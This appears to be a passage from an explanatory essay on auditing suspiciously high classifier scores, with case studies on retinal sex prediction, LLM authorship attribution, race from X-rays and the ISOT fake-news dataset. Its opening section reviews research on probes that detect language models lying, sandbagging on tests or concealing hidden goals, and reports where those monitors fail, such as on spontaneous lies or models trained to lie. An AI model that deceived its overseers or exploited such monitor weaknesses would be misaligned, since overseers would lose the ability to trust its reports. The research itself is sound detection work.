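In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes of this kind, varying the system prompts, the facts in the responses, the layer and the choice of tokens. The system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUROC on Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B. On Gemma, the layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%.

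Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect an intention to deceive, and that different kinds of deception need different probes. But the probes could also be detecting traces of the instruction, which would be compatible with the same results. Jayabahu found that such probes could tell the two instructions apart even when the response contained no claim that could be true or false.

A probe made with the default prompts had an AUROC of only 0.374 on one set of lies told under pressure. In one example, the probe flagged a truthful answer about safety problems as deceptive when the model was playing a Boeing spokesperson. The answer went against the role, so a probe that confuses deception with disobedience could make this mistake. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, found that earlier deception probes often flagged harmless sarcasm and recitation too.

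Choosing the best of 16 more specific prompt pairs for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. The higher figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the pairs by their scores on the same data. In a fairer test on 16 artificial datasets, each covering a known type of deception, the probe designed for that type beat the default probe on 12. Probes trained and tested on parts of the same dataset had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. The classes were therefore easy to separate within a dataset, but these scores don't show what separates them.

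### Evidence of a usable signal

Early deception probes generalized better than these failures suggest. Probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on scenarios outside their training data, including concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on tests. The responses in these scenarios had little in common with the simple facts used for training, so the probes had learned something that carries over to new settings.

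The usefulness of that signal depends on the threshold and the kind of lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that the early study's published code set its threshold incorrectly. Correcting the error reduced the share of lies caught at a 1% false positive rate from 96% to 73.2%, but did not change the AUROCs.

Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and kept only cases where the model's reasoning showed that it held the belief. When a prompt asked the model to lie, an early type of probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 and a balanced accuracy of 0.85. When the model had been trained to lie, these fell to 0.75 and 0.52. An AUROC of 0.75 means that some signal remained, but the old threshold no longer separated the classes.

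A pooled score can hide a detector's poor performance on one type of lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for lie detectors on two Llama models. When the researchers split the lies by origin, the detectors were almost perfect on lies the model had been told to tell but barely detected spontaneous ones.

Broader training data can help. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 groups of sources. In many of them, a true or false answer is followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and then an honest or dishonest reply. All four combinations occur, so neither the truth of the first answer nor the word "yes" is enough on its own to show whether the reply is a lie. They also balanced the classes and controlled for text length and the number of messages.

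They then tested a probe on two models that both denied, in the same words, having a certain hidden goal. Only one was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the text contained no clue to which one it was, but the probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995. With a threshold set on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

A difference between the two models unrelated to lying could in principle produce that result, though the probe had not been trained on either model. In another test, probes distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997. Differences between models can't explain the second result, because the test compared goals within one model. But the probes could still have been responding to a topic the model had trained on heavily, whether or not the model was lying about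 it.

Cooney and colleagues' probes had failed on hidden goals of this kind. The probe that separated the two denials was a small transformer that takes input from many layers and tokens, not a linear classifier, so the improvement may come from the data, the probe's design, or both.

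## Surprising scores that held up

The COVID-19 detectors and preterm-birth classifiers lost most of their apparent skill under better tests, but some equally surprising scores have held up. Networks can tell men's retinas from women's, identify which language model wrote a text, and predict a patient's recorded race from an X-ray. Each case involves three separate questions: whether the score replicates, what signal produces it, and whether it supports the claim people want to make. All three scores replicate, but researchers know far more about what the signal is in text than in X-rays.

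### Sex from retinal photographs

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye, including the retina, its blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Doctors had not thought it possible to tell a patient's sex from such a photograph. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97 on two test sets. One came from UK Biobank, a health study of mostly white, non-diabetic volunteers, and the other from EyePACS, a US screening service whose patients were mostly Hispanic and diabetic. Neither was an external test, because the training data came from the same two sources.

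The networks' weaker predictions help rule out one kind of leakage. If many patients had been in both the training and test sets, a network could have recognised them and predicted all their traits well. But the photographs explained only 13% of the variation in body mass index in UK Biobank and 9% of the variation in long-term blood sugar in EyePACS. Differences between cameras are also unlikely to explain the results in UK Biobank, which used one type of camera.

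Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) wrote in a letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that nobody had yet replicated the result. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) used a no-code tool to train a classifier on UK Biobank images. On other UK Biobank participants, its AUROC was 0.93 and its accuracy was 86.5%. Accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital, taken with a different camera model. Most of the errors were in diseased eyes. Accuracy was 85.4% when the fovea, the point of sharpest vision, was healthy and 69.4% when it was not. Korot and colleagues caution that some patients may be in both datasets, which they couldn't check because the records were anonymous.

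In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) trained new models on patients with a wide range of eye conditions. The AUROC was 0.80 for photographs, 0.84 for single cross-sections of the retina and 0.90 for three-dimensional scans. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy* also found the signal in diabetic patients, with men and women matched on age, ethnicity and severity of eye disease.

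To find the anatomy behind the score, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used explanations of a network only as a source of hypotheses:

1. They trained a network on a few thousand photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUROC was 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets, compared with 0.48 and 0.42 for a network trained on shuffled labels.
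2. They studied heat maps, along with photographs altered to look more male or more female to the network, and wrote down 14 possible differences between the sexes.
3. They measured all 14 on 100 new photographs, and nine were statistically significant.
4. They measured those nine on another 400 photographs, and five were significant again.

In men, the blood vessels had more nodes, more branches and a greater total length. They also covered more of one quadrant of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker. These five differences are not independent, since a vessel network with more branches will usually have more nodes too.

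The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists in about 15 minutes. When shown a man's retina beside a woman's, the doctors picked the man's 51.6% of the time before the lesson and 65.9% afterwards. Because each trial compared a man with a woman, 65.9% is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.66, similar to the network's. The lesson included 50 practice pairs with feedback, so the doctors may have learned other cues too.

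The known differences are too small to explain an AUROC of 0.97. The largest of the five, the number of nodes, separated the sexes by 0.30 standard deviations, which by itself gives an AUROC of about 0.58. An earlier model that combined measurements such as vessel angles and optic disc shape reached about 0.78 in young adults, according to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*. A 2026 paper, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still calls the specific features behind the networks' predictions elusive.

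Together, these studies are strong evidence that photographs capture differences between male and female retinas, but much weaker evidence that retinal photographs improve the prediction of heart disease, which was the purpose of the original work. Poplin and colleagues' network predicted major cardiac events within five years with an AUROC of 0.70 (95% interval 0.65 to 0.74). Age alone gave 0.66, and a network can estimate age from a photograph to within about three years on average, so the images may have added little beyond age.

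### Which language model wrote a text

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports a classifier that identified which of five chat models wrote a response 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers trained the classifier on 10,000 responses from each model and tested it on 1,000 more. Every model received the same prompts, so topic was not a confound.

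To locate the signal, they altered the responses in several ways and trained a new classifier on each version:

| Version of the responses | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 97.1% |
| Only the formatting, with the text replaced by a placeholder | 73.1% |
| Punctuation, formatting and extra spaces removed | 95.1% |
| The same, with the words shuffled | 88.9% |
| The same, with the letters shuffled | 39.1% |
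| Paraphrased by another language model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Shuffling the words destroys grammar and argument but keeps the vocabulary, so word choice alone must carry much of the signal. For example, Claude used "the" and "and" less often than the other models. But accuracy stayed above 90% even after paraphrasing and translation, which change the vocabulary. The signal is therefore redundant, so removing any one part of it has little effect.

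Sun and colleagues conclude from the rewritten texts that meaning matters more than exact wording. This goes too far, because a paraphrase can also preserve the order of points, the length of sentences and the amount of detail. The lower accuracy on summaries, which lose many of these features, could have either explanation. Since they retrained the classifier for each version of the texts, the one trained on the original texts may have relied on other cues.

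Other experiments used four smaller open models, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Classifiers trained on responses to one collection of prompts were 88 to 99% accurate on responses to three other collections. Asking the models for plain text lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%, and asking for at most 100 words lowered it only to 93.0%.

Accuracy also fell when the models were more alike, to 59.8% for four sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5. For responses that one model had produced with different methods of picking each next word, accuracy was 50 to 60%, where chance is 50%. The procedure evidently doesn't give high scores for every set of labels.

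The most convincing evidence was that changing the models' training text was enough to remove most of the signal or to create it. When Sun and colleagues trained two base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They then trained one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time.

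This mechanism also means the 97.1% may not carry over to newer models. Models that learn from similar synthetic text should be harder to tell apart, and a classifier trained on the 2024 versions may not recognise their successors.

The classifier also can't reliably establish who wrote an arbitrary text, because it always picks one of the models it was trained on. When the researchers replaced Grok with another model, Phi-4, in the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT.

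### Recorded race from X-rays

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they stress is a social category and not a biological one. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the AUROC for identifying Black patients was between 0.94 and 0.99. When they trained a network on one collection and tested it on another, the AUROC was still between 0.96 and 0.98.

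They then tested possible explanations:

| Test | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Body mass index only, no image | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses only, no image | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build, no image | up to 0.65 |
| X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.94 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, removed | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
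| Training data with equal rates of disease across races | 0.75 |

The last figure is lower than expected from the other figures on clear images. Disease may have contributed to the original score, or balancing the data may have left too few images for training. The 0.94 for X-rays without findings makes disease unlikely to be the main explanation.

No part of the image was essential. In most cases, one ninth of the image was enough for nearly the full score. The networks also did well on images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays, and still scored above chance when the whole image was reduced to 4 × 4 pixels. Gichoya and colleagues could not find any feature that explained the result.

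This resilience could come from a deep biological difference, but a diffuse shortcut would be just as hard to remove, as the hospital traces in the pneumonia study were. The networks did well even on data from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, which makes a simple scanner effect unlikely. However, staff can use different settings on the same machine, and those differences could still act as a shortcut.

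Later work points in that direction. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lotter, which found that recording settings, such as the position from which staff took the X-ray, contributed substantially to race detection. It also cites a study by Burns and colleagues, who predicted race from the distribution of grey levels alone, ignoring where each pixel was. *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (2024) notes that the direction of the X-ray beam can depend on how ill or mobile a patient is. Differences in care could therefore leave information about race in the image.

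*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also attributes race detection to how staff acquired the images, but its evidence is weak. The evidence comes from an AI system that describes differences between sets of X-rays, and the system's top-ranked description was right for only 47% of the known differences in a benchmark.

Studies of heart images suggest that the heart itself carries little information about race. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasounds at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that race was still easy to predict from heart MRI scans after the researchers removed the heart from the images, but harder to predict when they cropped the images tightly around it. The networks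 responded most strongly to fat under the skin and to image artefacts. Because fat is part of the anatomy, artefacts may not be the whole explanation.

Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can learn to detect race. They also say that AI models appear to use race when diagnosing disease, but their experiments don't show this. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network on diagnoses, froze it, and tried to predict race from its internal features. The AUROC was 0.64, far below the scores of networks trained to detect race. They also cite work by Glocker and colleagues in which a diagnostic network's features predicted race about as well as those of a network trained only on ordinary photographs. These results make a racial shortcut unlikely in those diagnostic models, though others may have one.

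### Which evidence is necessary

The three cases rely on the same four kinds of evidence, but a flawed result can have any one of them.

| Evidence | When it is necessary | How a flawed result could also have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A similar score on independently collected data | For any claim that goes beyond the original source | The new data have the same confound |
| A high score after removing a rival cue | For any claim about what the classifier detects | Traces of the cue remain, or the real culprit was never tested |
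| A score that varies with the strength of the signal | Never, but it helps | More data or richer images also make a confound easier to learn |
| A mechanism | For a claim about why the signal exists | The mechanism explains only part of the score |

Even after external tests and ablations, the cause of a high score can remain unknown, as it did for race. The same was true of the retinal result before anyone had identified specific anatomical differences. That result was easier to believe than the one for race because UK Biobank photographed men and women in the same way, whereas race can affect which hospital patients attend, how ill they are when they arrive and how staff X-ray them. Whether researchers have excluded the plausible rival explanations matters more than how many they have excluded.

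Researchers who can switch the signal on and off in an experiment may not need to rule out a long list of other explanations. Sun and colleagues could do this by retraining their models. Nobody can change a patient's sex or race to see how the image changes, but researchers could X-ray the same patients with different settings and measure how much the predicted race changes.

How much of this evidence is needed depends on the claim. A score that replicates is enough to support a warning that supposedly anonymous X-rays can reveal a patient's race, because the privacy risk is the same whether the network detects anatomy or exposure settings. Anyone claiming that the lungs or bones of racial groups differ would first have to rule out exposure settings as the explanation.

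## A full audit of one 99% result

When a score looks too good, it makes sense to run the cheapest tests first, since some take only minutes and can settle the matter. A reasonable order is:

1. Write down the claim, what the labels record and what score to expect.
2. Shuffle the labels to check the code.
3. Train on the metadata alone to look for fields that contain the answer.
4. Remove known leaks, such as duplicates, and score again.
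5. Delete the strongest features and shrink the training set to see how concentrated the signal is.
6. Change the topic or period of the test data, and correct for any change in the base rate.
7. Test on independent data, ideally where the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) applied most of these steps to ISOT, a widely used collection of real and fake news. The experiments with simple models took about twelve minutes on one ordinary processor.

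### The claim and the expected score

ISOT contains 21,417 real articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Published classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on it. This audit tests the claim that a classifier can distinguish true articles from false ones by their text.

The labels are a reason to doubt the result because they follow the publisher. A classifier that recognises Reuters could get every label right without judging any facts.

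Verma had no soft labels from which to estimate a ceiling, but there are reasons to expect one well below 99%. Negating one sentence can make an article false without changing its style, so judging truth usually takes outside evidence. Scores are also much lower on LIAR, a collection of short political statements that fact-checkers rated one by one. *SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2023), a review of 248 papers on misinformation detection, lists an accuracy of 0.64 for one system built on LIAR.

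### Shuffled labels and metadata

Verma's main classifiers are linear models that give a weight to each word and two-word phrase. With shuffled labels, the AUROC was 0.497. On a test set of 7,766 articles, an AUROC with no signal has a standard deviation of about 0.007, so 0.497 is consistent with chance. This result makes it unlikely that a bug passes test labels to the classifier, but like any label permutation, it can't rule out confounds.

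Next, Verma trained a classifier on the subject field alone, and its F1 was 1.000. Real articles have the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews" and fake ones have one of six others, so the field is effectively a copy of the label. A published score from a model that used this field doesn't show that the model can classify text. The dates are suspect too, because 2,926 fake articles fall outside the period that the real ones cover.

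However, a logistic regression that used only the title and body still had an F1 of 0.9935, so the subject field can't explain its score.

### Removing the known leaks

Reuters articles usually open with a city and the agency's name in brackets. This tag appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A rule that labels an article fake whenever the tag is missing would have an F1 of about 0.996, higher than the trained classifier's.

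There were also many duplicates. In a simple random split, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) had an exact copy in the training set. Verma removed each fault separately and then both together:

| Title and body text | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 0.9935 |
| Without duplicates | 0.9865 |
| Without the Reuters tag | 0.9886 |
| Without either | 0.9814 |

The tag alone would have been enough for a near-perfect score, but removing it lowered the score by only half a point because other cues could replace it. The test rules out the tag and exact copies as the main explanation for the high score.

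Memorisation probably explains only part of the drop from removing duplicates. By the formula given earlier, memorising 19.4% of the test articles adds about 0.2 points to an accuracy of 98.8%, but F1 fell by 0.7 points. About 96% of the duplicates were fake articles, so removing them also changed the base rate and the training data. Verma looked only for exact copies, so lightly edited reprints may remain.

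### How concentrated the signal is

If a few giveaway words were responsible for the high score, deleting them should lower it sharply. Verma deleted the words with the largest weights and every phrase containing them. F1 was 0.976 without the top 10 words, 0.960 without the top 100 and 0.926 without the top 1,000.

The classifier needed very little training data to score well. With 135 articles, F1 was 0.680, not much better than the 0.63 from always answering "fake". With 543 articles, 2% of the training set, it was 0.933. A classifier given only the titles reached 0.927.

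These results rule out a short list of giveaway words as the explanation, so filtering words won't fix the collection. They don't show that the signal is a shortcut, because an easy task with real signal also needs few examples, and people who invent stories may write differently from reporters.

The words are better evidence of a shortcut. The strongest included "said", "video", "image", "featured" and weekday names. Reuters attributes statements and dates events by weekday, while the websites embed videos and credit images. These habits identify a publisher but have little to do with whether a story is true.

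### Testing on different topics

To test whether the signal carries over to new subjects, Verma trained on Reuters political news and three of the six fake-news subjects, then tested on Reuters world news and the other three. The main classifier in this and later tests was a passive-aggressive classifier, another linear model, which had done best on the validation data.

F1 fell from 0.9905 on a random split to 0.8067. But the share of fake articles also fell, from 46.1% to 11.9%, which lowers F1 even if the classifier is as good as before.

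Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives formulas for correcting this. Let R be recall, F the false positive rate (the share of real articles flagged as fake), and r the ratio of fake to real articles. Then

precision = R / (R + F/r)

F1 = 2R / (1 + R + F/r).

R and F each describe one class, so they don't depend on the mix of classes. On the random split, R was 98.8% and F was 0.6%. On the new topics they were 95.0% and 5.5%. Putting both pairs into the formula at both base rates gives these F1 scores:

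| | 46.1% fake | 11.9% fake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rates from the random split | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Error rates on new topics | 0.943 | 0.807 |

Verma reached nearly the same corrected figure, 0.9427, by discarding real articles at random to restore the original base rate. Verma attributes most of the collapse to the changed base rate and a poorly placed threshold.

How much of the drop we attribute to the base rate depends on which change we apply first. The new base rate lowers the score by less than two points with the original error rates, but by almost 14 with the new ones. The two changes together lower the score far more than either alone, because false positives matter more when nearly nine in ten articles are real.

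### Base rate, threshold or lost discrimination

A lower F1 can have three causes, which leave different traces:

| What changed | Recall and false positive rate | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the base rate | Both stay the same | Stays the same |
| Only the effective threshold | Both rise or both fall | Stays the same |
| The ability to tell the classes apart | No threshold restores both | Usually falls |

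On the new topics, recall fell while the false positive rate rose. A misplaced threshold can't do that by itself, so the classifier must have become somewhat worse at separating the two classes. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.9995 on the random split to 0.9872 on the new topics. Given one positive and one negative example, it ranked them in the wrong order about one time in 2,000 on the random split and one in 78 on the new topics.

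The threshold also lowered F1. Choosing the best threshold with hindsight would have raised F1 from 0.807 to 0.889, about halfway to the 0.973 expected from the base rate alone. Finding that threshold in real use would require labelled articles on the new topics.

Verma relies mainly on average precision, which fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. This is the average, across all the fake articles, of the precision calculated over each one and every article the classifier scored higher. Average precision doesn't depend on the threshold, but it does depend on the base rate, although Verma describes it as independent of both.

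McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove formulas that make the difference clear. Let t be the output for a random positive case, F(t) the false positive rate with the threshold at t, q(t) the share of all cases above t, and π the base rate. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)

average precision = 1 − (1 − π) × average of F(t)/q(t).

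Only the second formula depends on the base rate. Random ranking gives an average precision equal to the base rate, so the chance level here fell from 0.461 to 0.119. In a simulation with a rare positive class, *Metrics reloaded* (2022) shows a classifier with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of only 0.32.

If Verma's classifier ranked the articles just as well at the original base rate, its average precision would be at most about 0.991. The loss from worse ranking is therefore between 0.8 and 5.2 points.

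The topic test also did not control for publisher, the main suspected cause of the high score, because all the real test articles still came from Reuters and all the fake ones from flagged websites. An AUROC of 0.987 suggests that most of the style signal transferred, at least to other subjects from the same kinds of publisher, although Verma concludes that it does not transfer.

### A time-ordered split and a larger model

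Verma also trained on older articles and tested on newer ones, and repeated all the splits with DistilBERT, a small transformer with about 66 million parameters. The "corrected F1" in the table is for a test set with the original base rate.

| Model and test | F1 | Corrected F1 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, random split | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.9995 |
| Linear, newer articles | 0.977 | 0.991 | 0.9993 |
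| Linear, new topics | 0.807 | 0.943 | 0.9872 |
| DistilBERT, random split | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.0000 |
| DistilBERT, newer articles | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.0000 |
| DistilBERT, new topics | 0.259 | 0.689 | 0.9654 |

Performance barely dropped on the time-ordered split. The linear model's F1 was lower, but this is fully explained by the low share of fake articles in the test set, 11.3%. The result rules out dependence on the events of a particular few months. It is not evidence against a shortcut based on house style, because publishers rarely change their style within a year or two.

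DistilBERT did better than the linear model on the random split but worse on new topics, where it flagged about 77% of the real articles as fake. Its recall on fake articles rose slightly, to 99.9%, so much of the drop in performance came from the threshold. The corrected F1 of 0.689 uses the old threshold, and the best threshold would have given 0.802, so the corrected figure exaggerates how much worse the model became at telling real articles from fake ones.

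Over five training runs, DistilBERT's AUROC on new topics averaged 0.946, with a standard deviation of 0.033, and its average precision was below the linear model's in every run. These results make it unlikely that the linear model was too weak to find a better signal, though testing one small transformer can't rule out that another model would find one.

The validation score did not reveal the problem, because the validation articles came from the same subjects as the training set. In the run where DistilBERT's test F1 was 0.259, its validation F1 was 0.9995. A team without labels from the new topics would have confidently picked this model.

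### Results on other collections

Finally, Verma trained the models on all of ISOT and tested them on 1,267 statements from LIAR. The AUROCs were 0.540 for logistic regression, 0.562 for the passive-aggressive classifier and 0.569 for DistilBERT. None was as accurate as always answering "real", which is right 56% of the time.

This test is partly unfair. The statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for ISOT articles, so they contain far fewer clues. A classifier that could recognise fabricated articles might still fail on single sentences. The labels are also harder to predict, because Verma had to split six grades of truth into two classes, with "barely true" in one and "half true" in the other. And if a system built on LIAR is only 64% accurate, one built on another dataset could hardly do much better.

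The result is therefore strong evidence that these models cannot judge whether a statement is true, but weak evidence about how well they would do on other full-length articles.

Blackledge and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) make a fairer comparison in *Transforming Fake News*. They trained seven models on ISOT and tested them on the Combined Corpus, which has nearly 80,000 articles, about half of them fake, from a wide range of sources. Accuracy was roughly 63 to 70%, and the best model fell from 99.7% on ISOT to 69.7%. Some signal evidently carries over to other articles, but much less than you would expect from the ISOT score.

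*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) reports a worse result, with an F1 of 1.000 on ISOT but an accuracy of 50.1% on WELFake, another collection of articles. Its figures need caution, because for the reverse test, from WELFake to ISOT, it reports an accuracy of 50.0% and a macro-F1 of 0.006. That is impossible with two classes of equal size, since a classifier that is right half the time has a macro-F1 of at least 0.33.

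None of these tests changes whether an article is true while keeping its publisher the same. Xiao and Mayer ran such a test on a published neural network that was 99.5% accurate on ISOT. They collected 100 articles from Reuters and 100 from The New York Times, then made half of each set false by changing names, negating verbs and altering statistics. The classifier was about 50% accurate on both sets.

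The sample is small, with a margin of error of about ten points for each newspaper or agency, and some of the reported error rates contradict each other. The result is still what one would expect from a classifier that recognises style. No classifier could reliably spot an altered statistic from the text alone, so the test is too hard for the narrow claim that ISOT models recognise unreliable websites, though it is fair for the claim that they detect false news.

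### From symptom to next test

The same signs appear in other fields, though each has more than one possible cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High score with shuffled labels | A bug, or a step that used the labels before the split | Move each step inside the training data and rerun |
| Metadata alone predicts the label | A field that copies the label or identifies the source | Drop the field, then check whether the main input reveals the same thing |
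| Score falls sharply without duplicates | Memorisation | Look for near-copies and split by source |
| Score stays high without the top features | An easy real signal or a diffuse shortcut | Find cases where source and label disagree |
| F1 falls but AUROC does not | A new base rate or a misplaced threshold | Recalculate F1 at the old base rate, then reset the threshold on separate cases |
| AUROC falls on new topics or sites | Cues specific to the old ones | Train on more of them and hold out whole sources |
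| Newer data cause no drop but another collection does | A stable shortcut, or different labels | Compare the label definitions, then vary the label within one source |

It is sensible to stop an audit when none of the remaining explanations would change the claim you intend to make. Verma could not have stopped after finding the subject field, because classifiers that didn't use it also scored 0.99. After the tests on other collections, it no longer matters exactly how much of the score comes from house style and how much from topic, because either way the result supports only the claim that the models can tell Reuters articles from those on a particular set of websites.

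If a score stays high after a check, the need for further checks depends on what the classifier is for. Someone who only wants to sort articles from the publishers in the dataset can stop after checking for leakage, but detecting false news requires first showing that the classifier works when true and false articles come from the same publishers. If the available data can't provide that test, the options are to collect new data or make a narrower claim.

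### What to report

*REFORMS* has 32 items in eight groups. Several of the items would have exposed the problems with ISOT before anyone trained a model. Under these items, researchers must name the population their claim is about, define the outcome variable, and explain why the data represent that population. For ISOT, they would have to explain how articles from one news agency represent true news in general.

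Three further items on leakage ask researchers to show that pre-processing used only the training data, explain how they handled duplicates and related cases, and justify every feature. The checklist also asks them for uncertainty estimates, evidence of external validity and the settings where they do not expect the findings to hold.

Kapoor and Narayanan offer a narrower tool called the model info sheet, a template in which researchers argue point by point that their result is free of leakage. They say it would have revealed the errors in all four civil war studies described earlier, errors that readers couldn't have found from the papers alone. The template covers only leakage, and it can't stop researchers from making false statements.

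It also helps to report a classifier's recall and false positive rate at the threshold people will use, because readers can then calculate precision for their own base rate. With Verma's error rates on new topics, only about 15% of flagged articles would be fake if 1% of all articles were fake.

Outsiders can check such reports only if they have the code and data. Verma released the code and fixed the random seeds, and two runs of the linear models gave identical results. But when Xiao and Mayer looked for the data and code behind 50 papers on misinformation networks, they found complete methods or data for only 14 without contacting the authors.
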